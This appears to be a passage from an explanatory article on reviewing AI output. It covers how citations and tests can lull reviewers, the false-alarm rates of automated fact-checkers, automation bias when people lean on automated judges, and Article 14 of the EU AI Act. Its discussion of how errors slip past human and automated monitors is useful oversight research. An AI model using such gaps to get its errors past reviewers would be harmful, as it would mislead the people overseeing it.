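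Sources and tests can make checking faster, which matters when it takes much longer than the work itself. Patrick Hall, an AI specialist at George Washington University, gives American Banker the example of loan documents that take an agent three minutes to prepare and a person 11 hours to verify. In Lijo's model, faster checking also lowers the escape rate. But Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which people treated the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. A citation could therefore lead reviewers to check less. An experimenter can test for this by planting a claim with a real source that doesn't support it, then recording whether reviewers open the source and whether they catch the error.

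Automated review doesn't get tired, but it raises false alarms. The fact-checking system that Zhao and colleagues built agreed with human judges on 89% of facts, and checking each answer took about seven minutes and cost about 7 cents. Suppose the system is right 89% of the time on both true and false statements, and checks 1,000 statements of which 10 are false. It will catch about 9 of the false ones but also flag about 109 true ones, so only about one flag in 13 will be a real error. People reviewing the flags may soon start to dismiss them. Newer systems are probably more accurate, but the fewer errors the AI under review makes, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms.

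Separate automated judges could be particularly useful for agents. After reviewing the failed runs, Wang and colleagues concluded that independent judges could have caught many of the mistakes by reading the evidence the agents had ignored, although they didn't test this.

An automated reviewer can also make people less careful. Suppose a person misses 50% of errors and an automated reviewer misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, 10% of errors get past both. If the person relaxes and starts to miss 80%, 16% get past both. If the person also misses every error that the automated reviewer misses, 20% get past both, and the human review adds nothing. An evaluation therefore has to test the person and the automated reviewer together.

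### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some attention to over-reliance. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a company that provides a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The company must also enable the people assigned to oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to remain aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias. The article doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require tests with seeded errors.

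Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since Skitka's training on it did not reduce omission errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. It also argues that the duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. Under an amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
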